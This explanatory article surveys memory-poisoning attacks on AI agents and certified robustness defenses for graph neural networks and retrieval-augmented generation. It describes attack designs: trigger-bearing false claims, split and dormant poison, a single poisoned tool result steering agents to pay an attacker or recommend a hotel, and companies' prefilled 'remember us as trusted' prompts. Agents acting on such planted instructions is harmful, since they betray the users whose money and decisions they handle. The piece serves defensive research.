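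MemPoison, the attack they designed in response, makes the trigger part of the claim, so that the sentence makes little sense without it. The trigger resembles a proper name, which language models tend to copy exactly. For example, an invented company name could be both the trigger and the subject of the false claim. The attacker then tunes the trigger much as AgentPoison does, so that text containing it forms a tight cluster away from ordinary memories.

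Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on a personal, a medical and a financial agent, each with 2,000 genuine memories. An attack succeeded if the agent followed the planted claim when answering a question that contained the trigger. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the three agents.

| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves text word for word | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
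| A-Mem | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to MINJA because these tests planted one record by default, while MINJA normally plants many. Even so, the drop from the first row to the last suggests that success against a simple store does not reliably predict success against a modern memory system. MemPoison's own success rate on Mem0 fell to zero when the attacker put the trigger next to the claim instead of working it into the sentence.

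MemPoison still succeeded at least 90% of the time after 40 rounds of harmless conversation, during which the system routinely merged, updated or forgot memories.

The choice of model made more difference. On Hermes, MemPoison succeeded every time with three of the seven models tested, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude saved the poison in 20% of cases. In a separate test, a memory system did the saving and Claude only answered questions, and the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Claude may be better at rejecting suspicious claims before they are saved than after.

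MemPoison still needs a trigger in the victim's request. PipePoison, an attack by Zang and colleagues, instead targets any request on a chosen subject, such as investment advice. The attacker runs drafts through local copies of several memory systems and scores how well each draft survives writing ($w$), gets retrieved ($r$) and influences the answer ($u$). Each stage then gets a loss:

$$\ell_w = 1-w, \qquad \ell_r = w(1-r), \qquad \ell_u = wr(1-u)$$

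If a draft scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, the losses are 0.40, 0.06 and 0.27, which add up to $1-wru$, the shortfall from complete success. The attacker works on writing next because it has the largest loss. Influence has the lowest score, but a more persuasive claim doesn't help if the system never saves it.

PipePoison achieved the attacker's goal 73.4% of the time across 12 combinations of agent and memory system, compared with 54.3% for the best earlier attack. The planted memories competed with 1,000 genuine ones, including some with the correct answers. When the victim's system differed partly from the attacker's copies, PipePoison still succeeded 66% to 69% of the time.

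### Poison that looks harmless when saved

In *MemPoison*, a benchmark unrelated to the attack of the same name, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied poison that becomes harmful only later. An attacker might split a claim into several memories: Harrow has two accounts, the newer one has lower fees, and the newer one ends in 9934. No single memory is an instruction to pay a different account, but together they may lead the agent to do so. An attacker might also plant an instruction that applies only when the agent prepares the month-end report.

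The researchers ran the benchmark's 1,227 cases on ten models. The agent's later response matched the attacker's goal in 45.4% of cases with a single false record, 51.7% with split poison and 76.7% with dormant poison. Checking new memories for consistency before saving them lowered the rate to 4.8% for single false records, but only to 27.8% for dormant poison.

To test whether the pieces of split poison really work together, Gao and colleagues removed retrieved memories and measured how much the answer changed. Let $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ be the effects of removing memories $i$ and $j$ separately, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the effect of removing both. Their interaction is

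$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

If the false answer needs both memories, removing either one corrects it, so all three effects are 1 and the interaction is also 1. If each memory does separate harm, the effects add up and the interaction is 0. The interaction averaged 0.18 for split poison, which suggests that the pieces depend on one another somewhat.

This dependence is also a weakness, because the search has to return all the necessary pieces at once. In tests with checks on new memories, 38.6% of split attacks got past the checks but failed because the search didn't return all the pieces together.

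### One poisoned tool result in five memory systems

Most of these studies test the agent soon after the poison enters its memory. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues followed agents through up to 60 tasks, with memory carrying over from each task to the next. Of the benchmark's 155 task sequences, 93 stay within one domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack messages), 31 mix the four domains, and 31 repeat the mixed sequences with about 48 earlier user conversations already in the agent's memory.

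The attacker intervenes only once, by adding text to one tool result, usually during the first task. The text is meant to make the agent take a particular action in later tasks, such as sending $10 to the attacker's account or recommending a certain hotel. In most runs, a language model first improved the text by testing drafts in a separate environment, using a description of the memory system under attack.

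The five memory systems store information differently. A-MEM keeps linked notes, Mem0 extracts facts, and Memora links facts to records of the sessions they came from. Graphiti builds a knowledge graph. Letta has a searchable archive, plus a small core memory that it adds to the model's context for every task. The table shows the results for improved poison in single-domain sequences, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the model.

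| Memory system | Runs where poison was stored | Later tasks where it was retrieved | Retrievals that led to the attacker's action | All later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% |

How often a system stores the poison is a poor predictor of the eventual harm. Graphiti stored the poison in every run yet had the fewest affected tasks. It saves the full text of each session, but its searches return only the relations extracted from that text. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the saved session contained the poison word for word, but the relations the search returned did not.

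An agent that ignores the poison at first may still act on it later. With Mem0, the agent carried out the attacker's action in 9.7% of runs during the poisoned task, but in 21.0% of later tasks. A test that ends with the first session would miss most of these actions.

Improving the text raised the share of later tasks affected from 15.3% to 46.3% for Letta, but only from 7.8% to 9.3% for Graphiti. Letta's share rose mostly because the agent acted on the poison more often once it had retrieved it.

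Letta's top ranking depends partly on the model. With GPT-5.4-mini, the same poison affected 4.9% of later tasks on Letta but 48.7% on Memora. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the poison in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15.1%. Graphiti had the lowest rate with all four models tested.

### Why a long history changed the ranking

Poison affected far fewer tasks in the longer, more varied sequences. The table gives the share of later tasks affected.

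| Memory system | One domain | Mixed domains | Mixed domains after a long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

Letta went from the highest rate to the lowest, but the long history accounts for only part of the fall. Most later tasks in the mixed sequences are also unrelated to the attacker's goal. An agent comparing rental cars has little reason to send a payment, even if it remembers an instruction to do so. Without the long history, poison on Letta affected 38.1% of tasks in its own domain and 6.4% of tasks in other domains.

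The rest of the fall, from 14.3% to zero, probably comes from Letta's core memory. Poison that gets into the core reaches the model in every task, even unrelated ones. In the mixed sequences without a history, Letta still retrieved the poison in more than half of the tasks that began over 30 tasks after the attack. With a long history, Letta stored the poison almost as often, in 96.0% of runs, but retrieved it in only 7.9% of later tasks, down from 55.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta moved into its core and how it summarized new information.

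They didn't test this explanation directly, but another experiment supports it. When they planted the poison halfway through the single-domain sequences, after Letta had already saved several tasks, it affected 6.7% of later tasks instead of 46.3%. The same change slightly raised Mem0's rate, from 21.0% to 25.0%.

On A-MEM and Memora, the history mainly made searches less likely to return the poison, because more entries competed with it. The agent retrieved the poison in 38.0% of later tasks on A-MEM, down from 70.0%, and in 44.2% on Memora, down from 74.4%. When it retrieved the poison, it acted on it roughly 12% of the time, about as often as before.

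The zero result for Letta doesn't show that a well-used memory is immune, because the attacker's drafts were tested only in runs that began with an empty memory. Poison designed for a full one might do better. On Memora, poison affected only 5.3% of later tasks after the long history, but 45.2% of runs included at least one affected task.

### How poison copies itself

Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the agent retrieves a memory poisoned in the original session, from propagation, in which it retrieves a poisoned memory written later. For example, if the purchasing agent pays account 9934 on Thursday, its record of the payment is a new poisoned memory, separate from the note it made on Monday.

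Both occurred in all five systems. In Letta, 23% of poisoned retrievals included a later copy with basic poison, and 54% did with improved poison, nearly always alongside the original. For A-MEM, the share rose from 40% to 63%, and in 13% of cases the agent retrieved only copies, so deleting the original memory would not have helped.

Copying may make an attack more persuasive, because several memories that agree look like an established practice. However, the experiments don't show how much of the added success came from copying. An agent that follows poisoned memories more often also writes more records of doing it, so the extra copies could be a result of the attack's success rather than a cause.

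MemoryDojo may also understate how far poison would spread in some systems. It leaves retrieved memories out of the session record it sends to be saved, so the agent creates a copy only when it repeats or acts on the poison. A system that saved everything the model had read could copy the poison in every session that retrieved it.

Saved procedures could make the problem worse because some agents revise them after use. Dash and colleagues warn that such an agent may treat a harmful step as proven because it ran without an error. Later revisions may build on that step. The researchers' benchmark doesn't measure how often this happens.

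### Companies that plant recommendations

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to poison the memories of AI assistants. Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services.

The links were typically behind a button offering to summarize a web page with AI. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. The assistant receives the instruction as though the user had typed it, so the company doesn't need to hide anything in the page. Free software tools generate such buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to get a website into an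 assistant's memory.

This is good evidence that companies are attempting the attack, but not that it has harmed anyone. The figures count distinct prompts, not how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. Microsoft's example of an executive who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. Microsoft also notes that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases researchers could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier.

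## What a certificate for a graph guarantees

The studies of poisoned memories, like most of those on text and graphs, test a system against known attacks, so a defense that passes may still fail against a new one. A certificate is a proof that no set of edits within a stated limit can change an output. The largest number of edits it covers is called the certified perturbation size.

Certificates that work with any type of graph neural network (GNN) mostly rely on voting. In randomized smoothing, one model votes thousands of times, each time on a copy of the graph with random changes. In partition and voting, many models are trained on separate parts of the graph, and each votes once. With both methods, a label that wins by a wide margin can lose some votes and still win, and the proof bounds how many votes it could lose to a given number of edits.

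### Voting on noisy copies

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, describe a simple form of randomized smoothing. They write the graph as a list $\mathbf{s}$ with one entry for each pair of nodes, which is 1 if an edge joins the pair and 0 if not. To make a noisy copy, they keep each entry with probability $\beta$ and flip it with probability $1-\beta$. Any GNN can serve as the base classifier $f$, which labels the copy. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

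$$g(\mathbf{s}) = \arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\big(f(\mathbf{s}\oplus\epsilon)=c\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the random set of flips, and $\oplus$ applies them to the graph.

This protects against an attacker because random flips can undo an edit or produce the same change by chance. The original and edited graphs therefore have many noisy copies in common, and $f$ must treat those copies alike. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, state the resulting bound for an original graph $x$, an edited graph $\tilde x$ and a random process $\phi$ that adds the noise:

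$$\rho(p) = \min_{h:\ \Pr(h(\phi(x))=y)=p}\ \Pr\big(h(\phi(\tilde x))=y\big)$$

The number $p$ is the share of noisy copies of $x$ that receive the winning label $y$. The minimum is taken over every classifier $h$ that could have produced that share, including ones far more fragile than the real GNN. If $\rho(p)$ is above 0.5 for every edited graph within the budget, $y$ keeps its majority, so the smoothed label cannot change.

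Suppose a fraud model labels a firm genuine in 90% of noisy copies, each made by flipping 30% of the entries, and an attacker then edits one link. That link is in its original state in 70% of the copies of the original graph, but in only 30% of the copies of the edited one. The most fragile classifier consistent with the 90% figure answers "genuine" whenever the link is in its original state, and in two thirds of the other copies:

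$$0.7 + 0.3\times\tfrac{2}{3} = 0.9$$

On the edited graph, the same classifier answers "genuine" in a smaller share of copies:

$$0.3 + 0.7\times\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.77$$

This is still a majority, so no single edit can change the label. With two edits, the worst case is exactly 50%, which isn't a majority, so the certified perturbation size is 1. Wang and colleagues proved that certifying a larger size with this kind of noise requires knowing more about the classifier.

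The 90% is only an estimate, because nobody can run the model on every possible noisy copy. Instead, the defender runs it on a sample of copies and calculates a lower limit for the true share. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least about 89%, and uses 89% in the bound. Each certificate therefore has a 0.1% chance of resting on a misleading sample, with a true share below the limit, in which case it may be wrong. A firm that certified 1,000 labels this way should expect up to one such certificate.

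### Different rates for adding and deleting edges

Flipping every entry at the same rate works badly on real graphs because they are sparse. Cora-ML, the citation graph from the Nettack tests, has about 0.2% of the possible links. Flipping 1% of the entries would delete about 80 real links and add about 39,000 random ones. The average paper would gain 28 false links, about five times its number of real links. Bojchevski and colleagues make the same point but count each link in both directions, which gives 78,961 new links.

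Their solution is to use two rates:

$$\Pr(\phi(x)_i \neq x_i) = \begin{cases} p_- & \text{if } x_i = 1\\ p_+ & \text{if } x_i = 0\end{cases}$$

The noise deletes existing edges with probability $p_-$, which can be high, and adds missing ones with probability $p_+$, which has to be very low. The certificate then has separate budgets for deletions and additions.

Bojchevski and colleagues measured the benefit of separate deletion and addition rates on the nodes' own data. In Cora-ML, this data records the words each paper contains and is also sparse. With a single rate of 10% for both, the average certificate covered about two changes. With a deletion rate of 80% and an addition rate of 1%, it covered 12.7 deletions or 4.9 additions.

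Certificates against added edges were the hardest to obtain, because a low $p_+$ leaves little noise to mask an added edge. This is a problem for a supplier graph, where outsiders can usually only add links. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the GNNs they tested was really robust to changes in the graph's edges.

Wang and colleagues used a single rate, flipping 30% of the entries. On Cora, a similar citation graph, their certified accuracy was 55% for 5 edits, 50% for 10 and 49% for 15. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model labels correctly and whose certified perturbation size is at least the stated number of edits. They considered only edits to the target paper's own links, so the figures don't cover indirect attacks through its neighbors.

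With half of the entries flipped, certified accuracy stayed the same however many edits the attacker made, because the noisy links were completely random and the model could learn only from the papers' text. GNNGuard was also immune when it deleted every edge, because that too left only the text.

### AuditVotes

In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the noisy copies before the model labelled them. Their method scores each pair of nodes by how similar their own data is. It then deletes links between the least similar pairs in the noisy copy and adds links between the most similar ones. It also discards votes in which the model has low confidence. Lai and colleagues proved that discarding votes doesn't invalidate the certificate, provided that each decision to discard depends only on the noisy copy.

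The table compares AuditVotes with the method of Bojchevski and colleagues on three citation graphs. The figures for 20 edits are certified accuracy.

| Graph and type of edit | Plain smoothing, no edits | Plain smoothing, 20 edits | AuditVotes, no edits | AuditVotes, 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, deletions | 78.1% | 48.8% | 81.1% | 66.7% |
| Citeseer, deletions | 70.0% | 51.7% | 73.3% | 65.9% |
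| PubMed, deletions | 78.8% | 58.7% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Cora-ML, additions | 14.0% | 14.0% | 75.2% | 71.3% |
| Citeseer, additions | 14.7% | 14.7% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| PubMed, additions | Out of memory | Out of memory | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The improvement for deletions is substantial. For additions, Lai and colleagues report that AuditVotes raised certified accuracy on Cora-ML by 409%, but the comparison is misleading because plain smoothing, the baseline, had an accuracy of 14%, no better than guessing among Cora-ML's seven topics. It did this badly because the noise added 20% of all missing links, giving each paper about 560 random neighbors. Bojchevski and colleagues introduced separate noise rates for adding and deleting links to avoid this.

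AuditVotes copes with so much noise by rebuilding the graph from the papers' text. In the rebuilt Citeseer graph, 89.5% of the links joined papers on the same topic, compared with 80.3% in the original. On Citeseer and PubMed, certified accuracy didn't fall between 0 and 20 added links. This suggests that the model relied mostly on the text, which the attacker in these tests couldn't change, and very little on the original links.

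Collecting the votes takes almost all of the computing time. On Cora-ML, training took 13 seconds with plain smoothing and 31 seconds with AuditVotes, while labeling the 10,000 noisy copies took about nine minutes with either method. Both certificates assume that the attacker edits the graph after training, so they don't protect against attacks such as Metattack that corrupt the training itself.

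### Splitting the graph among many classifiers

PGNNCert, which Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) present in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, covers edits made before training and doesn't need random sampling. It assigns each edge to one of $S$ subgraphs using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any text into a number that looks random. It hashes the identifiers of the edge's two nodes, divides the result by $S$ and uses the remainder to choose the subgraph. Each subgraph keeps all the nodes and their data but only the edges assigned to it. The defender trains one classifier on each subgraph, and the classifiers vote on each label.

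The subgraph an edge is assigned to depends only on the edge's two nodes, so adding or deleting one edge can't move any other. The edit therefore affects one subgraph, one classifier and at most one vote. Training must also be deterministic, so that a classifier whose subgraph hasn't changed comes out the same.

The certified perturbation size is

$$P = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - \mathbb{I}(y_a > y_b)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

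Here $n_a$ is the number of votes for the winning label $y_a$, and $n_b$ is the number for the runner-up $y_b$. A tie goes to the label with the lower index. The indicator $\mathbb{I}(y_a > y_b)$ is 1 if the winner has the higher index, and so would lose a tie, and 0 otherwise. The formula divides by two because changing one vote can move it from the winner to the runner-up, narrowing the gap by two. The brackets mean rounding down.

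Suppose 60 classifiers vote on a supplier, with 41 for "genuine" and 19 for "fraudulent", and "genuine" has the lower index. Then

$$P = \left\lfloor \frac{41 - 19 - 0}{2} \right\rfloor = 11$$

If 11 edits each change a vote, the result is 30 to 30 and the tie goes to "genuine". A twelfth edit could make it 29 to 31. If "genuine" had the higher index, it would lose the tie, and $P$ would be 10.

### Counting a new node

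Attackers can also add nodes. If someone registers a shell company and links it to 12 firms, those 12 edges may fall into 12 different subgraphs and change 12 votes. This exceeds the budget of 11, so the certificate no longer guarantees the label. The label might still stay the same, since two of the edges could fall into the same subgraph or some of the affected classifiers could vote as before.

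The division described so far is edge-centric. Li and colleagues also offer a node-centric version, which replaces each edge with two arrows, one in each direction, and puts all the arrows leaving a node into the same subgraph. In a GNN, a node affects others only through its outgoing arrows, so the shell company can influence only one classifier, however many links it has.

The two versions count an attack differently:

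| Edit | Edge-centric count | Node-centric count |
|---|---|---|
| Add or delete an edge between existing nodes | 1 | 2 |
| Add or delete a node with 12 edges | 12 | 1 |
| Change the data of a node with 12 edges | 12 | 1 |

These are the counts for labeling nodes. An edge counts twice in the node-centric version because its two arrows may be in different subgraphs. If the vote were again 41 to 19, the node-centric certificate would cover 11 shell companies with any number of links, but only five new links between existing firms. That version would suit a supplier portal where registering a company is easy. The count for new and deleted nodes assumes that those nodes aren't among the labeled examples used for training.

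The last row is disputed. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that changing any node's data could affect every classifier, because every node's data appears in every subgraph. They accept this part of the guarantee only for models that label whole graphs.

### What PGNNCert can certify

Using 60 subgraphs, Li and colleagues certified that 58.8% of the test papers in Cora-ML were classified correctly and that 25 edits could not change those classifications. In a separate comparison, dividing the graph lowered ordinary accuracy on Cora-ML from 73% to 68%. Accuracy on other datasets usually fell by five points or less, but on one it fell from 99% to 88%.

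Li and colleagues also tested models that label whole graphs. In the two datasets below, each graph represents a protein, and the model predicts whether the protein is an enzyme. Each column gives certified accuracy against a given number of edge edits.

| Dataset and division | 0 edits | 5 edits | 10 edits | 15 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS, edge-centric | 74.4% | 51.8% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
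| PROTEINS, node-centric | 77.8% | 47.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| DD, edge-centric | 79.2% | 57.8% | 33.0% | 6.3% |
| DD, node-centric | 77.1% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The budget covers edits to all the training graphs together. The guarantee for DD almost disappears once an attacker can change 15 of the roughly 420,000 edges in its training graphs.

In practice, 15 edits may not cause that much damage. When Li and colleagues ran Metattack with 40 edits on Cora-ML, accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%. But Metattack wasn't designed to fool a set of voting classifiers, and Gosch and colleagues know of no established way to adapt gradient-based attacks to such a set. The true robustness therefore lies somewhere in the wide gap between the certificate and the result of the best available attack.

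The defense takes more computation mainly because the defender trains 60 classifiers instead of one, which can take up to 60 times as much work. The defender can train them in parallel.

### Models that do better by ignoring the graph

Even without an attack, dividing a sparse graph leaves each classifier very few links to learn from. Splitting Cora-ML's links among 60 subgraphs gives each classifier about 133 links for 2,810 papers. In a typical subgraph, more than 90% of the papers have no links, so the classifier must classify them from their text alone.

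Gosch and colleagues therefore compared PGNNCert with a simple neural network that reads only each node's own data. Editing links can't affect this network, so its certified accuracy is the same however many links an attacker edits. In their tests on citation graphs, using PGNNCert's own code and data splits, the simple network had higher certified accuracy throughout. They call PGNNCert's guarantees against link edits "vacuous", because discarding the graph would give better protection. Their comparison covers the labeling of nodes, not of whole graphs.

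The same test would be useful for AuditVotes. In Gosch and colleagues' experiments, the simple network was 74.0% accurate on Cora-ML, while AuditVotes had a certified accuracy of 71.3% against 20 added links. The two studies trained their models on different data, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they raise the question of how much of AuditVotes's certified accuracy depends on the graph.

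Using more subgraphs raises the possible budget but makes each subgraph sparser. Even a unanimous vote of $S$ classifiers can withstand at most $\lfloor S/2 \rfloor$ changes, or 30 when $S$ is 60. Image classifiers have less trouble with this limit because splitting 50,000 training images into 1,000 groups still leaves 50 in each. This method has achieved 50% certified accuracy against 392 changed labels.

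Gosch and colleagues' own method, ST-GPA, adds invented links to each subgraph. It trains a GNN on the few real links, joins pairs of nodes that the GNN most confidently puts in the same class, and trains a second GNN on the result. Each subgraph's invented links depend only on that subgraph, so an edit to a real link still affects just one vote. With 800 subgraphs, ST-GPA's ordinary accuracy was typically 70% to 80%, and its certified accuracy was higher than the simple network's for a range of budgets.

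ST-GPA can also certify against attackers who change the training labels, by giving each classifier a share of the labels and letting it guess more labels. The guarantee is much weaker when an attacker can change both links and labels. The smaller citation graphs were too sparse for this combined version to use more than about ten subgraphs, and it could certify hardly any papers against even one edit.

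The method also relies on linked nodes usually belonging to the same class. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help when at least 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. A fraud graph may not meet this condition, since a fraudulent supplier has good reason to trade with honest firms. Inventing links is slow on large graphs, and Gosch and colleagues could not scale that part of ST-GPA to a graph of 169,343 papers.

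Dense graphs may be easier to certify. Lai and colleagues tested AGNNCert, a related method for edits made after training, on a graph of 2.4 million products with about 50 edges each. Using 100 subgraphs, it was 84.2% accurate with no edits and 83.0% certifiably accurate against 30 edge edits. The whole process took about an hour. In Geisler and colleagues' earlier attacks on a product graph of this size, a model that didn't use the edges was roughly 60% accurate. If that figure also holds for Lai and colleagues' test data, AGNNCert guarantees higher accuracy than that model achieves, but only against 30 edits to a graph with 62 million edges.

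### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate proves that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. If all 60 classifiers wrongly label a supplier as genuine, the formula gives that label the largest possible certified perturbation size. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, but researchers can calculate it only because they know the correct labels of their test nodes. A firm screening a new supplier would know the certified perturbation size but not whether the label was right.

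If an attacker had already forged enough links to change a supplier's label when the firm computed its certificate, the certificate would protect the wrong label. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that if the attacker has made few enough edits, the unknown clean graph is also within the certificate's budget and would receive the same label, so the forgeries haven't changed it. Forged links count as deletions, because deleting them would restore the clean graph, and deletions are easier to certify than additions. To rely on this, the firm would need to know the maximum number of links the attacker could have forged.

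The budgets are also small for an attacker who can write to the graph freely. The limit of 30 edits for 60 classifiers is well below the roughly 400 edits that Metattack made in Cora-ML, or the 50 to 100 false facts that ROAR needed. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, likewise describes certified methods as covering only restricted kinds of attack and modest budgets.

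The same budgets look more adequate against an attack on a single node. Nettack's limit works out at seven or eight edits for an average paper in Cora-ML, which a certificate for 11 edits would cover. But the certificate doesn't stop an attacker from making a twelfth edit, and a supplier with a simple script could submit hundreds of links through a portal. The guarantee is useful only if the firm also limits how many links an outsider can add, for instance by having an employee approve each one, and prevents the same person from returning under another company's name.

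## Carrying certificates over to retrieval

Ordinary RAG puts all the retrieved passages into one input, where a single forgery can affect how the model reads the rest. The proofs used for graph models don't apply because there are no separate votes to count. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which instead asks the model the same question separately for each passage, then combines the answers so that a few bad passages can't decide the result.

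### Reading each passage separately

The simplest case is a multiple-choice question, where each passage's answer counts as one vote and the model can abstain if a passage is irrelevant. Suppose the purchasing agent retrieves ten passages about Harrow Castings. Seven give account 2210, one gives account 9934 and two don't mention an account. If an attacker replaces two of the seven with forgeries that give 9934, 2210 still wins by 5 to 3. Replacing three ties the vote at 4 to 4, so the certified perturbation size is two.

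An attacker who can only add passages may find it harder to change the answer. New passages push out the lowest-ranked ones, which may not support the right answer. If the two silent passages and the one for 9934 ranked last, 2210 would still lead by 6 to 4 after four forgeries. Xiang and colleagues mostly assume this kind of attacker.

Free-form answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count as votes for the same answer. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question using only the remaining keywords, without the passages. With ten usable answers and the default settings for short questions, a keyword must appear in at least two answers to be kept. An attacker with one poisoned passage can't add a keyword that appears in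 no genuine answer, but can cause one that appears in a single genuine answer to be kept. With two poisoned passages, the attacker could add any keyword by making it appear in both answers, unless the operator raised the threshold, which would also discard more genuine keywords.

To certify an answer, the researchers sort the keywords into those that always survive, those that never do and those whose survival the attacker controls. They run the model on every subset of the last group and keep the worst answer. If that group has more than about 15 words, there are too many subsets to try, and they count the certification as a failure.

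Keywords lose too much information for long answers, so RobustRAG has a second version that combines the passages one token at a time. The model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and the system adds up the probabilities. A passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so one or two forged passages can't change the choice when the top token is far ahead of the runner-up. When the two are close, the system can use the token that the model would have predicted without any passages.

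The table shows results for the voting version on multiple-choice questions and the keyword version on the rest. Each set had 100 questions, and the certificates allow for one poisoned passage among ten.

| Model and questions | Accuracy without retrieval | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA (multiple choice) | 9% | 81% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 8% | 71% | 38% |
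| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 30% | 61% | 26% |
| Llama 2 7B, RealtimeQA (multiple choice) | 21% | 78% | 69% |
| Llama 2 7B, RealtimeQA | 2% | 64% | 34% |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 10% | 56% | 31% |

RealtimeQA consists of questions about the news. On its free-form questions, with no attack, Mistral-7B was 69% accurate with ordinary RAG and 71% accurate with RobustRAG, so the defense did not reduce accuracy. The certified figure of 38% means that for 38 of the 100 questions, no single planted passage, whatever it contained, could make the answer wrong.

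A model that retrieves nothing is immune to a poisoned corpus, so its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B scored 30% without retrieval, more than the 26% that RobustRAG could certify. Retrieval did much better in the other five rows, and even on Natural Questions it doubled Mistral-7B's accuracy when there was no attack. Gosch and colleagues found that graph certificates also sometimes guaranteed less than a model that ignored the graph.

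As with graphs, computing certified accuracy requires known answers, but here it also requires a clean set of passages. A firm that used RobustRAG therefore wouldn't receive a certificate with each answer.

### Contradictions and source rank

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers to decide which documents to trust. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one statement contradicts another, compares every pair of answers. The result is a contradiction graph with a node for each document and an edge between any two whose answers contradict each other. The system finds the largest set of documents with no edges between them and gives them to the language model all at once. If two sets are equally large, the system picks the one with higher-ranked documents.

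ReliabilityRAG's two main guarantees cover which documents the system selects, not whether the final answer is right. Under the first, the system selects exactly the genuine documents if fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the NLI model makes no mistakes, and genuine documents never contradict one another.

The second guarantee allows for mistakes by the NLI model but covers fewer malicious documents, at most a fifth of the total. If the model's errors are independent and rare enough, the chance of selecting any malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. However, the permitted error rate shrinks too. With $m$ genuine documents, the model must wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than $1/(2m)$ of the pairs of genuine documents. This limit is about 6% for ten documents with two malicious, and just over 1% for 50 documents with ten malicious.

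Shen and colleagues' NLI model is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. If its error rate on genuine pairs were 9%, the theorem wouldn't apply even to ten documents. In simulations that assumed a 5% error rate on genuine pairs, malicious documents rarely got through until they made up about three of ten documents, or seven of twenty. This is encouraging, but the simulations also assumed independent errors, whereas an attacker who finds a wording that fools the NLI model can reuse it.

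Using rank makes sense for web search, where reaching the top result is difficult. For longer lists, the system samples pairs of documents, favoring those near the top. In tests with 50 documents, the final selection included a malicious document for 0.8% of questions when it ranked last and 61.4% when it ranked first. In a company folder, the retriever ranks passages by their similarity to the question, so the forged notice about Harrow would come first and its rank would help the attacker. Shen and colleagues suggest that other settings could use different signals of reliability, such as citation counts for academic papers.

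### Fragments and averaged embeddings

RAGPart (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025, *RAGPart & RAGMask*) acts during the search. It cuts each document into fragments and embeds each one. With five fragments, there are ten ways to choose three. RAGPart averages the embeddings in each combination, runs ten searches and keeps the documents returned most often. If the attacker has copied the question into one part of a document to raise its score, the other fragments dilute the effect.

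The proof assumes that a combination is harmful only if it contains at least two poisoned fragments. If two of a document's five fragments are poisoned, three of the ten combinations contain both, which is a minority. If three are poisoned, seven combinations contain at least two, and the protection fails. An attacker doesn't have to respect this assumption, so the result isn't a certificate in the strict sense.

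RAGPart also can't stop a document that is false throughout. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that Berlin is the capital of France, which is a good match for a question about France's capital. CRCP, the attack that puts a complete false answer in every chunk, produces such documents.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines embeddings after the search. By default, it retrieves eight texts and forms all 56 combinations of three. It treats each combination as a point and looks for the smallest ball that is centered on one of the points and contains more than half of them. It then averages the three embeddings in the central combination, and the language model receives this average instead of the original passages.

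For this to work, combinations without any poison must be in the majority. With $K$ retrieved texts, $\varepsilon$ of them poisoned, and combinations of $n$ texts, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

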